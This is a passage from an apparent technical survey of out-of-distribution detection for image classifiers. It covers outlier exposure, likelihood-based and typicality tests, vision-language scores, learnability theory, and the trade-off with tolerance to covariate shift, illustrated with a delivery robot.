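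The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second is the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniform distribution, weighted by the constant *λ* (0.5 for images in the main experiments). If an outlier produces probabilities of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, as the power line did, this second cross-entropy is 2.09. Its minimum is ln 3, or 1.10, reached when all three probabilities are equal. After training, the detector can use the maximum softmax probability as before.

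The experiments fine-tuned existing classifiers in this way and tested them on unfamiliar images from other collections. The outliers were small web images for the first three classifiers in the table, and ImageNet photographs from outside the usual 1,000 classes for the other two. The false-alarm columns follow the paper's reversed convention, in which the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images.

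| Familiar data | False alarms before (%) | False alarms after (%) | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3 | 0.1 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3 | 14.0 | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5 | 28.2 | 0.665 | 0.906 |

The training outliers did not have to resemble the test images closely. The house-number classifier, trained with natural pictures as outliers, also became better at detecting emojis.

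### Which outliers to use

The choice of outliers still matters. A network trained on outliers made by adding noise to familiar images memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other unfamiliar images. Images from a generator trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary also did little to improve detection. On CIFAR-10, they raised the false-alarm rate from 32.3% to 37.3%, while real outliers reduced it to 11.8%.

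The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved as the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30, but hardly at all beyond that, and 50,000 web images worked almost as well as the larger sample. If the outliers differ from the familiar data in some obvious way, the network can learn to separate the two by superficial cues. In the text experiments, detection was much better when the researchers first processed the outlier text to look more like the familiar text.

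Outlier exposure therefore assumes that whatever separates familiar images from the collected outliers will also separate them from things nobody collected. Li and colleagues tested a related method, which gives outliers their own class, by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the outlier class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. Engineers would normally use far more than two kinds of outlier, so the test probably exaggerates the problem. However, when they tried standard outlier exposure with a varied collection, it improved detection on most benchmarks but not on handwritten digits, and it made the network less accurate on shifted images of familiar classes.

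### A softer target for outliers

A uniform target also ignores how much an outlier resembles each familiar class. If the familiar classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus is an outlier, but it looks more like a truck than a cat. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that forcing the three probabilities to be equal erases this relationship and can reduce the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images.

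Their method softens the network's own prediction for the outlier with a temperature *T*, as ODIN does, and uses the result as the training target. Suppose the school bus has a logit of 3 for "truck" and 0 for the other two classes, which gives "truck" a probability of 0.91. At a temperature of 3 the target is 0.58, so training lowers the network's confidence but keeps "truck" as the most likely class. A very high temperature would bring back the uniform target, and a temperature of 1 would leave the prediction unchanged. The network learns *T* during training, within a range of 1 to 10.

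The table gives FPR95 in the usual sense, in per cent. All the networks are ResNet-18s, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Familiar data | Test images | No outliers | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 48.2 | 19.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 31.7 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 54.8 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 58.7 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
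| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 54.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 35.4 | 35.2 | 33.1 |

AOE improved on plain outlier exposure in every row, but usually by only two or three points. A fixed temperature of 4.5 did nearly as well as the learned one on CIFAR-10's far-OOD images, while 3.5 and 5.5 did no better than uniform targets. The main benefit of learning the temperature may therefore be that engineers do not have to choose it.

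More surprisingly, neither method helped much on ImageNet-200, even though the training outliers came from the other 800 ImageNet classes. Two methods that change the training without using outliers reached about 25% on the far-OOD images there. The large gains on CIFAR's near-OOD images may overstate the methods' benefit, because the training outliers and some of the near-OOD test images both came from Tiny ImageNet, although their classes did not overlap.

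### Why low likelihood looks like the natural test

A *generative model* learns the distribution of the inputs, *p*(*x*), without labels. It seems to offer a way to detect unfamiliar inputs without collecting examples of them. Where *p*(*x*) is low, the classifier had few training examples to learn from, so its answer is unreliable and the system should reject the input. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces this idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

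Some generative models calculate *p*(*x*) exactly. An *autoregressive* model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones, and the log-likelihood of the image is the sum

ln *p*(*x*) = ln *p*(*x*₁) + ln *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + ln *p*(*x*_D | *x*₁, …, *x*_D₋₁)

A *flow* such as Glow uses a reversible function *g* to turn an image into a point in a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian:

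ln *p*(*x*) = ln *p*_z(*g*(*x*)) + ln |det(∂*g*/∂*x*)|

The last term corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around the image. In both cases, training adjusts the model to make the training images as likely as possible.

### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood of SVHN's house-number images under the model. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

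| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test | 2.389 |

The model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs it had trained on. The average gap between the two test sets is about 3,300 bits per image, or about 1.1 bits for each of the image's 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3). A detector that rejected images with low likelihood would therefore reject the photographs before the house numbers.

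The same thing happened with PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder, a third type of generative model. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. The effect did not occur in reverse, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

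The stretching term in Glow was the part of the formula that favoured house numbers, but the effect persisted in a version of Glow where that term is the same for every image. Nalisnick and colleagues then found that the two collections have similar average pixel values but the house numbers vary less around those averages, so that SVHN, in their words, "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

A simple Gaussian shows why this matters. Suppose a model has learned that each pixel value has mean 0 and variance 1. For data with mean 0 and variance *s*², the average log-density per value is

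−½ ln(2π) − *s*² / 2

The average log-likelihood is −1.42 for the familiar data and −1.04 for data with a variance of 0.25. The less varied data have the higher average because they stay closer to the peak of the model's density.

Nalisnick and colleagues derive a similar result for the simplified Glow by approximating its log-density around the shared mean. The result predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the model's parameters are. They call the approximation crude, but it agrees with another test, in which reducing images' variance by turning them grey raised their likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods.

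Outlier exposure can partly correct a generative model's failure to detect unfamiliar images. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, an autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-10 separated house numbers from familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.158, far worse than chance. The model was then trained further, with a penalty unless it rated outliers less likely than familiar images by a fixed margin. This raised the AUROC to 0.758, but catching 95% of the house numbers would still have meant wrongly flagging 87% of the familiar photographs.

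### Cancelling the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a related problem in genetics in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They wanted to detect DNA from bacteria that were absent from a classifier's training data, but the likelihoods of known and unknown bacteria largely overlapped, with an AUROC of 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C among the four DNA bases, a general property that is a poor guide to whether the bacterium is known.

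Their solution treats each input as a *background*, described by such general statistics, and a *semantic* part, which contains the patterns specific to the familiar classes. It compares two generative models. One trains on the familiar sequences, and the other trains on copies in which random substitutions, typically at 10 to 20% of positions, have destroyed most of the specific patterns. The score is

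*S*(*x*) = ln *p*(*x*) − ln *p*₀(*x*)

where *p*₀ is the background model. If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels.

For example, suppose a known bacterium has log-likelihoods of −340 under the main model and −346 under the background model, while an unknown one has −330 and −331. The main model alone would rank the unknown bacterium as more familiar. Subtracting the background log-likelihood gives 6 for the known bacterium and 1 for the unknown one, which reverses the order.

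Ren and colleagues report that the ratio clearly outperformed raw likelihood on images and gave state-of-the-art results on their bacterial data. They chose the substitution rate using some unfamiliar examples, bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, and tested on bacteria discovered later. They also found that simulated unfamiliar data could be used to choose the rate. The method assumes that novelty appears in the semantic part of an input, so if a new input differs only in its background, the subtraction may remove the evidence that it is new.

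### Typical and likely are different

Another reply starts from the fact that samples from a high-dimensional distribution can lie far from its point of highest density. In a standard Gaussian with *d* dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about √*d* away, or about 55 when *d* is 3,072. There is so much more space at that distance that it outweighs the lower density. The model would therefore almost never generate a point at the centre, even though the density there is higher than at any sample.

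Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers are in a similar position. Samples from the model trained on CIFAR-10 never looked like house numbers, despite their high likelihood. Their test asks whether a batch of *M* inputs has roughly the average log-likelihood expected of the model's own samples, and rejects the batch if

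|(1/*M*) (−ln *p*(*x*₁) − … − ln *p*(*x*_M)) − *H*| > *ε*

Here *H* is the model's entropy, estimated as the average of −ln *p*(*x*) over the training images. They set *ε* by drawing many batches from held-out familiar images and measuring how far each batch's average is from *H*.

In the CIFAR-10 figures above, the familiar test images differ from the training average by 0.078 bits per dimension and the house numbers by 0.997, so the test would easily separate the two collections. Individual images vary more than these averages, so a large batch is easier to test than a single image, but a delivery robot may see a fallen power line only once.

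The test can fail when unfamiliar inputs have about the same likelihood as familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that its success on the same pair of datasets varied greatly between generative models.

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that "typical" depends on which property one checks, so someone still has to decide which differences matter. In the Gaussian example, a point whose coordinates are all 1 lies exactly √*d* from the centre, which is a typical distance. But its coordinates average 1, while those of a real sample would almost always average within a few hundredths of 0. The centre has a typical average but an untypical distance.

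### The ratio a detector needs

Li and colleagues argue that *p*(*x*) is the wrong quantity even when the model estimates it perfectly. A detector should estimate how probable it is that *x* came from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability rises with the ratio

*p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the density of familiar data. Knowing only the denominator does not determine the ratio. An input can be rare among familiar data and even rarer elsewhere.

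In their example, the input is a single number. Familiar data come from *N*(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar data come from *N*(2, 1). The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is exp(2*x* − 2), which increases with *x*. At *x* = 3 it is 55, and at *x* = −3 it is 0.0003. The density of the familiar data is the same at both points, so a likelihood test gives them the same score.

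Now suppose the generative model is *N*(*μ*, 1) and training can only adjust *μ*. The best density model has *μ* = 0. The table shows how detection changes as *μ* decreases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *μ*² / 2, measures how badly the model fits the familiar data.

| *μ* | Divergence from the familiar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.921 |
| towards −∞ | towards ∞ | 0.921 |

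With *μ* far to the left, inputs become less likely under the model as *x* increases, which matches the order given by the ratio. The AUROC therefore approaches its maximum as the density model's fit worsens without limit. However, if the unfamiliar data came from *N*(−2, 1) instead, the same model would have an AUROC of only 0.079. Moving *μ* helps only if the engineer knows on which side the unfamiliar data will appear.

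Density also depends on how one measures the input. If an engineer replaced every *x* with Φ(*x*), the share of familiar data below it, the familiar data would spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every input would then have the same density, so likelihood could not rank them. The ratio of the two densities would not change, because the conversion multiplies both by the same factor.

The conflict also appears in real features. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, as the Mahalanobis score does. As they moved the covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, the familiar features became less likely under the model, but detection of new classes steadily improved.

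Newer generative models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct images from noisy versions, and used its training loss as the detection score. The model detected photographs of plants and animals from another collection reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it often reconstructed accurately despite never training on them.

Any use of the ratio needs a substitute for *p*(*x* | OOD), which is unknown. Ren and colleagues use a background model built from damaged copies of familiar data, and outlier exposure provides examples from another substitute distribution. A substitute works only to the extent that it resembles the unfamiliar inputs the agent will encounter.

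### Comparing an image with words

A vision-language model has learned from images and text that cover far more than the robot's three classes. Maximum concept matching (MCM) uses such a model to detect unfamiliar inputs without further training. The engineer supplies the names of the familiar classes, and the model measures the similarity *s* between the image and each name. MCM treats these similarities as logits and scores the image by the maximum softmax probability at a temperature *T*.

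MCM assumes that an unfamiliar image will not match one familiar name much better than the others. Like other softmax scores, it depends only on the differences between the similarities. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as discarding the *level* of the match and keeping only its *sharpness*. If a photograph of a pedestrian has similarities of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.25 to "pedestrian", "bicycle" and "bin", and the power line has similarities of 0.24, 0.20 and 0.19 to the same names, both score 0.976 at a temperature of 0.01.

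NegLabel adds words that have little to do with the familiar classes. It chooses them from WordNet, a large database of English words, and measures how much of the total match goes to the familiar names:

*S*(*x*) = *F* / (*F* + *N*)

*F* is the sum of exp(*s* / *T*) over the familiar names, and *N* is the same sum over the added words. If the added words include "cable" and its similarity to the power line is 0.27, the power line's score falls to about 0.05. The pedestrian, with a similarity to "cable" of perhaps 0.18, keeps a score of almost 1. The power line would also score close to 1 if no added word had a similarity to it above about 0.15.

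The added words serve the same purpose as outlier images, but they don't require collecting images or retraining the network. NegLabel relies on some word on the list matching the unfamiliar thing better than the familiar names do. Its selection procedure adapts little to the familiar classes. When De la Jara and colleagues changed those classes, 89.5 to 93.0% of the selected words were the same as those for ImageNet, and the words that helped on ImageNet harmed detection on some other data.

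### Asking a model to judge the scene

Some vision-language models can write answers to questions as well as compare images with text. An engineer can give such a model a camera frame and ask whether anything in it could make the pavement unsafe for a delivery robot. Some robot monitors use language models this way.

Unlike MCM and NegLabel, this approach does not require the engineer to list the possible answers. The model can name a fallen power line even if those words appear in neither the familiar classes nor an added list. It can also use the relations between objects. A life-size picture of a pedestrian in an advertisement may match "pedestrian" well, so comparing the image with names gives no warning, but a model that judges the whole scene may recognise that the figure is printed on a bus shelter.

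A written answer is also harder to use as a detection score. MCM and NegLabel return a number, so an engineer can set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. With a written answer, the engineer first has to get a number, for example by asking the model for a rating or using the probability it gives to "yes". Rewording the question slightly can change the result, and writing an answer usually takes longer than comparing an image with a stored list.

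Prompting also relies on the assumption that the model has learned enough about an unseen object, or about similar ones, to describe it correctly. The prompt must also specify what is normal for the particular robot, because a street market may be familiar to a model trained on pictures from around the world but new to a robot trained on empty pavements.

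## Why detection fails, and where it conflicts with tolerance

An engineer who adds a detector to a robot wants to know how likely it is that an input came from a different source than the training data. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier instead measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images (feature-based scores) or how unsure the classifier is about which familiar label to give (logit-based scores). The scores work when these quantities rise for unfamiliar inputs, as they tend to. Li and colleagues identify common situations in which they don't, and conclude that no adjustment to the scoring formula will repair the approach.

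### Features that overlap

Training reinforces only the features that help a network separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it labelled about 95% of new images of these classes correctly. The features it computed for dog images, however, almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks by fur or legs alone, which dogs also have.

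Three classes is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The hardest unfamiliar images came from *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which contains photographs of things outside those classes. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the network's features, then tested it on new images from the same two groups. A deployed detector has no examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive, so they treat this "oracle" as the best that any feature-based score could do. They measure the remaining error as 1 minus the oracle's AUROC.

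That error fell slowly as networks grew. The largest network was ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data with the DINOv2 method. Its error was still over 5%, so the oracle ranked the unfamiliar image as the more familiar one in more than one pair in 20. Li and colleagues call the error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because their oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the features of one layer. A curved boundary or an earlier layer might separate more of the images.

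### Features that do not matter

A score can obscure evidence of novelty that is present in the features. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1 for familiar images, and a new object differs from those images by four standard deviations in only one feature. A detector using that feature alone would have an AUROC of about 0.995. The Mahalanobis score adds up the squared deviations of all 100 features, and random variation in the other 99 reduces its AUROC to about 0.77.

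Li and colleagues measured this effect by using both familiar and unfamiliar images to find the most informative directions in feature space. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to those directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

An engineer can't copy this procedure, because the useful directions depend on what the robot will meet. In one transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those photographs but made detection of textures, plants and animals much worse. Methods such as ViM, which choose directions from familiar images alone, did little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis score on ImageNet-OOD with these transformers.

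### Doubt about the label

Overlapping features also weaken logit-based scores, since the network computes its logits from those features. These scores can also mistake ambiguity for novelty. If a person is pushing a bicycle along the pavement, the robot's classifier may give similar scores to "pedestrian" and "bicycle", although the scene is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs likewise show objects from several classes. Networks were less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones, and logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

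A classifier can also be confident about something new. Li and colleagues showed dogs to a small network trained only on cars and trucks, and it labeled them trucks as confidently as it labeled real trucks. Larger networks made similar mistakes. When the unfamiliar images were striped textures, logit-based scores from networks trained on ImageNet were about as good as chance at telling them from familiar images.

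Across 14 ImageNet models and three unfamiliar collections, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy scores all averaged over 60%. Better networks helped, with the FPR95 of the maximum logit on ImageNet-OOD falling from 84.6% with a ResNet-18 to 44.8% with ViT-G/14. Adding a feature-based score to a logit-based one helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections.

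Li and colleagues report a similar failure in language. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training data covered many genres, and the unfamiliar sentences came from image captions. At the usual threshold, logit-based scores accepted at least 95% of the captions, as a random score would. But the caption data use the same three labels, so a system that should tolerate new subject matter may be right to accept them. This test is therefore weaker evidence against the scores than the tests with new classes.

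### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

A common response is to ask several networks. Networks in an *ensemble* train separately on the same data, and engineers hope that they will agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Bayesian* methods do something similar with a single network by keeping a probability distribution over its weights. Both make it possible to split the uncertainty of a prediction:

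*H*(average prediction) = average *H*(prediction) + disagreement

Here *H* is the entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. The average entropy is the *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. The disagreement is the *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which weights are right.

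The table shows three scenes with an ensemble of two networks that choose between "pedestrian" and "bicycle".

| Scene | "Pedestrian", network A | "Pedestrian", network B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Fallen power line | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Mannequin in a doorway | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

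Epistemic uncertainty separates the power line from the ambiguous but familiar scene, which total uncertainty can't do. It misses the mannequin because both networks have learned the same features and make the same mistake.

Li and colleagues also argue that with unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian model has no uncertainty left about its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty disappears even though unfamiliar objects still exist. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian last layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from an ImageNet network. More training data made it worse at detecting other classes, until its detection performance was close to that of an ordinary network without Bayesian uncertainty.

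This argument applies most directly to models whose weights can be determined by the familiar data, such as that single layer. In a large network, many settings of the weights may fit every familiar image and still disagree on other inputs, so some epistemic uncertainty could remain even with unlimited data, but nothing in the training makes those settings disagree about a mannequin.

### Whether a detector can learn without unfamiliar examples

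These experiments leave open whether some other learning method could succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, addressed this with PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory, the standard mathematical account of when a learner can generalise from a finite sample. Their learner receives *n* labelled familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. It must produce a rule that labels familiar inputs and rejects the rest. If a share *α* of the inputs in use are unfamiliar, the rule's expected loss is

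*R*(*α*) = (1 − *α*) *R*ᵢₙ + *α* *R*ₒᵤₜ

where *R*ᵢₙ and *R*ₒᵤₜ are its average losses on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is *learnable* if, as *n* grows, the learner's loss approaches the lowest loss available to any rule it could have chosen. It must do so at a guaranteed rate for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

When *α* is unknown, they prove that learning requires the following for every *α*:

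min *R*(*α*) = (1 − *α*) min *R*ᵢₙ + *α* min *R*ₒᵤₜ

Each minimum is over the available rules. The equation holds only if a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best performance on both groups at once.

Overlap breaks this condition. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and unfamiliar ones between 1 and 3. Accepting everything makes *R*ᵢₙ zero and rejecting everything makes *R*ₒᵤₜ zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But any rule must accept or reject the inputs between 1 and 2, where half of each group lies. If *α* is 0.5, the lowest possible loss is 0.25. The best rule accepts the overlap when *α* is below 0.5 and rejects it when *α* is above 0.5, but a learner trained only on familiar data can't determine whether *α* is above or below 0.5.

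If every pair of distributions is possible, detection is unlearnable for any set of rules that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. Ruling out overlap between the distributions doesn't generally solve the problem. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite *VC dimension* (the largest number of points that the available rules can divide into two groups in every possible way) is enough for learning. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even with no overlap and a finite VC dimension, because the familiar examples don't show how far the familiar region extends.

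For standard neural networks and for softmax or energy scores, they found that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A large enough network can then learn it. Digital images meet this condition, but the guarantee has little practical value because a 32-by-32-pixel colour image with 256 levels per value has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions.

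In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, which depends on neither a threshold nor *α*, so the impossibility doesn't come only from having to choose a threshold without knowing *α*. They conclude that engineers should expect to need different detectors for different situations.

### Cases where learning succeeds

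Detection can be learned in more cases when the possible data are restricted. Engineers usually have a fixed collection of familiar data sets, so Fang and colleagues consider a finite number of familiar distributions. If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each familiar distribution has a rule that is nearly optimal for it and for every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany it. They also show that far-OOD detection is learnable under suitable conditions, including with a nearest-neighbour score. They leave near-OOD detection open because similar classes may overlap.

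In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition of learning. *Uniform* learnability requires a single sample size, set by the desired accuracy, that is enough in every case. *Non-uniform* learnability lets the number of examples needed vary between cases with no overall limit, but the learner must still stop and deliver the required accuracy. They ignore class labels and consider only whether to accept or reject an input.

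| Assumption about the data | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar regions do not overlap | No | No |
| The regions are more than a known distance *τ* apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
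| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same, with familiar data that have a probability density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum size |

Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. In one artificial case, the familiar inputs are a million points scattered along a line, and the unfamiliar inputs are another million points in the gaps. After 1,000 examples, the learner can't distinguish a familiar point it hasn't seen from an unfamiliar one. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no method can guarantee an expected loss below *α*(1 − *α*) for all such cases, where *α* is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If that share is 10%, the bound is 0.09, compared with a loss of 0.10 from accepting everything. Their proof also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable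 whenever a sufficiently simple set of rules contains a perfect one.

If the gap *τ* is known, a detector can simply accept every input within *τ* of a training example. No unfamiliar input can be that close, so the detector never accepts one, and with enough examples it rejects few familiar inputs. However, it can need an enormous number of examples. Five intervals that reach 1 unit in each direction can cover a line of length 10, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 10 takes at least 3.9 billion balls of radius 1. Real features usually occupy only a small part of the space, which reduces the number, but the theorem doesn't quantify the reduction.

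Detection can be learnable without a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs if the density of familiar inputs is smooth. A density that can't jump must thin out before it reaches the unfamiliar region, so a detector can reject the thin edge while wrongly rejecting few familiar inputs.

Another method, based on convexity, accepts every point that lies between training examples. It fails when most familiar inputs lie on the edge of their region. If they lie on a circle, for example, a polygon drawn through any finite number of them touches the circle only at its corners, so nearly every new familiar point falls outside it.

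Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks satisfy assumptions like these. The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't rule out good results on any particular set of images. But a delivery company can't verify *τ* for objects it hasn't seen. The gap would also have to exist in the features the detector uses, but in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs lay among those of cats.

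### How tolerance interferes with detection

A network tolerates rain if wet and dry images of the same street produce nearly the same features and predictions. A detector that relies on those features then has little evidence of the rain. Li and colleagues point out that designers build networks this way on purpose. A convolutional network responds in much the same way wherever an object appears in the image, and data augmentation trains networks to respond similarly under other changes. Detecting covariate shift from such a network's predictions therefore works against its design.

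In principle, a robot could tolerate every covariate shift and flag only new kinds of objects, but current detection scores don't separate the two cleanly. *ImageNet-OOD* compared photographs of new classes with drawings and other renditions of familiar classes that were about equally far from the training images in appearance. Detectors flagged the renditions more reliably. In another demonstration, familiar images underwent a modest covariate shift that changed neither the correct label nor the network's prediction. Their energy score was then higher than that of only 83.7% of the ImageNet-OOD photographs. The figures for ViM and ReAct were 61.6% and 61.4%.

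Improving detection can also reduce tolerance. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure and another without it. They then tested both on photographs of the same classes from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these shifted images by over 10%, averaged over three training runs. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

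Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain about such a wide range of images. The choice of outliers may also have contributed. They were small ImageNet photographs, and STL-10 and CINIC-10 also contain ImageNet photographs, so the network could have learned to associate their general appearance with outliers. That wouldn't explain the loss on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The experiment used one type of network and one outlier collection, so the loss may differ in size for a robot's camera. An engineer who uses outlier exposure should still retest the classifier in rain and at dusk.

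Separate detectors for semantic and covariate shift could avoid some of the conflict. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent and describes a use for detecting each. A semantic detector would report that a bicycle belongs to no known class, while a covariate detector would report that night has fallen and that the system may make more mistakes even on familiar objects. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for finer distinctions, because two covariate shifts can carry different risks and need different responses. For example, removing noise from the image helps with a noisy sensor but not with a new camera angle.

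### Accepting familiar things in unfamiliar conditions

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose changing the detector's task so that it flags only new classes as OOD, not familiar classes whose appearance has changed. Their *full-spectrum* test therefore adds shifted images of familiar classes to the familiar group.

One of their benchmarks uses a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The shifted images are house numbers and scanned postal digits, and the near-OOD images are letters and clothing. The table compares AUROC with and without the shifted digits.

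| Score | Letters, ordinary test | Letters, full-spectrum | Clothing, ordinary test | Clothing, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.888 | 0.325 | 0.994 | 0.397 |
| ODIN | 0.899 | 0.290 | 0.997 | 0.385 |
| SEM | 0.995 | 0.967 | 0.950 | 0.802 |

Shifted digits make up 78% of the familiar images in the full-spectrum test, so the figures for maximum softmax imply that it ranked a shifted digit above a letter in only about 17% of pairs. A detector could do almost perfectly on the ordinary test without recognising any digits. A score based only on image style, calculated from the averages and standard deviations of the network's first layer, reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on both letters and clothing in that test.

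SEM, the method that Yang and colleagues introduce, tries to remove the influence of style:

SEM(*x*) = ln *p*(*x*) − ln *p*(*x*ₙ)

Here *p*(*x*) is the density of the network's final features, which reflect both content and style, and *p*(*x*ₙ) is the density of the first-layer statistics, which mostly reflect style. The subtraction works like the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, with style in place of the background.

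The subtraction is exact only if content and style are independent. It added little to SEM's success on near-OOD images. The density of the final features alone had an average AUROC of 0.873 on letters and clothing, and subtracting the style term raised this only to 0.885. The subtraction helped more with far-OOD images, raising AUROC from 0.608 to 0.697.

SEM's advantage was also smaller on photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its near-OOD AUROC was 0.757, against 0.716 for maximum softmax, and its FPR95 was still 87%. When the familiar data were chest X-rays, including images from other hospitals, SEM detected CT scans and bone X-rays with an average AUROC of 0.972. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 photographs was only 0.525, even though they look nothing like X-rays. The photographs' style may have been so improbable that subtracting the style's log-density raised their scores.

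### Using unlabelled data from deployment

SCONE, the method in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), tries to improve tolerance and detection together. It uses "wild" data collected where the system operates, a mixture of ordinary familiar images, familiar classes under new conditions and new classes. The images don't need labels for their class or for which of these groups they belong to. SCONE trains a detector on them while also trying to make the classifier more accurate under covariate shift.

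The detector must keep its boundary some distance from the familiar training images, or a small change in the weather could push an image of a pedestrian across it. Suppose the detector accepts any score above 0, and training pushes clean images of pedestrians to at least 5. Rain that lowered a score by 3 would leave it above 0 and so not cause an alarm.

The paper reports improvements in both detection and accuracy under covariate shift. A delivery company could collect wild data cheaply, since its robots already record their routes. Unlike ordinary outlier exposure, the method also gives the classifier images from the conditions it will face. But SCONE still depends on how well the unfamiliar objects in those recordings represent the ones the robots meet later, and they may not resemble them.

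### Flagging likely errors

Accepting every familiar object isn't always safe, because the classifier may still mislabel it. A network trained on handwritten digits may misread a house number, but a full-spectrum detector should still accept the image. An alternative is to flag inputs that the classifier is likely to mislabel, whatever the reason. The table shows how the goals differ for the delivery robot.

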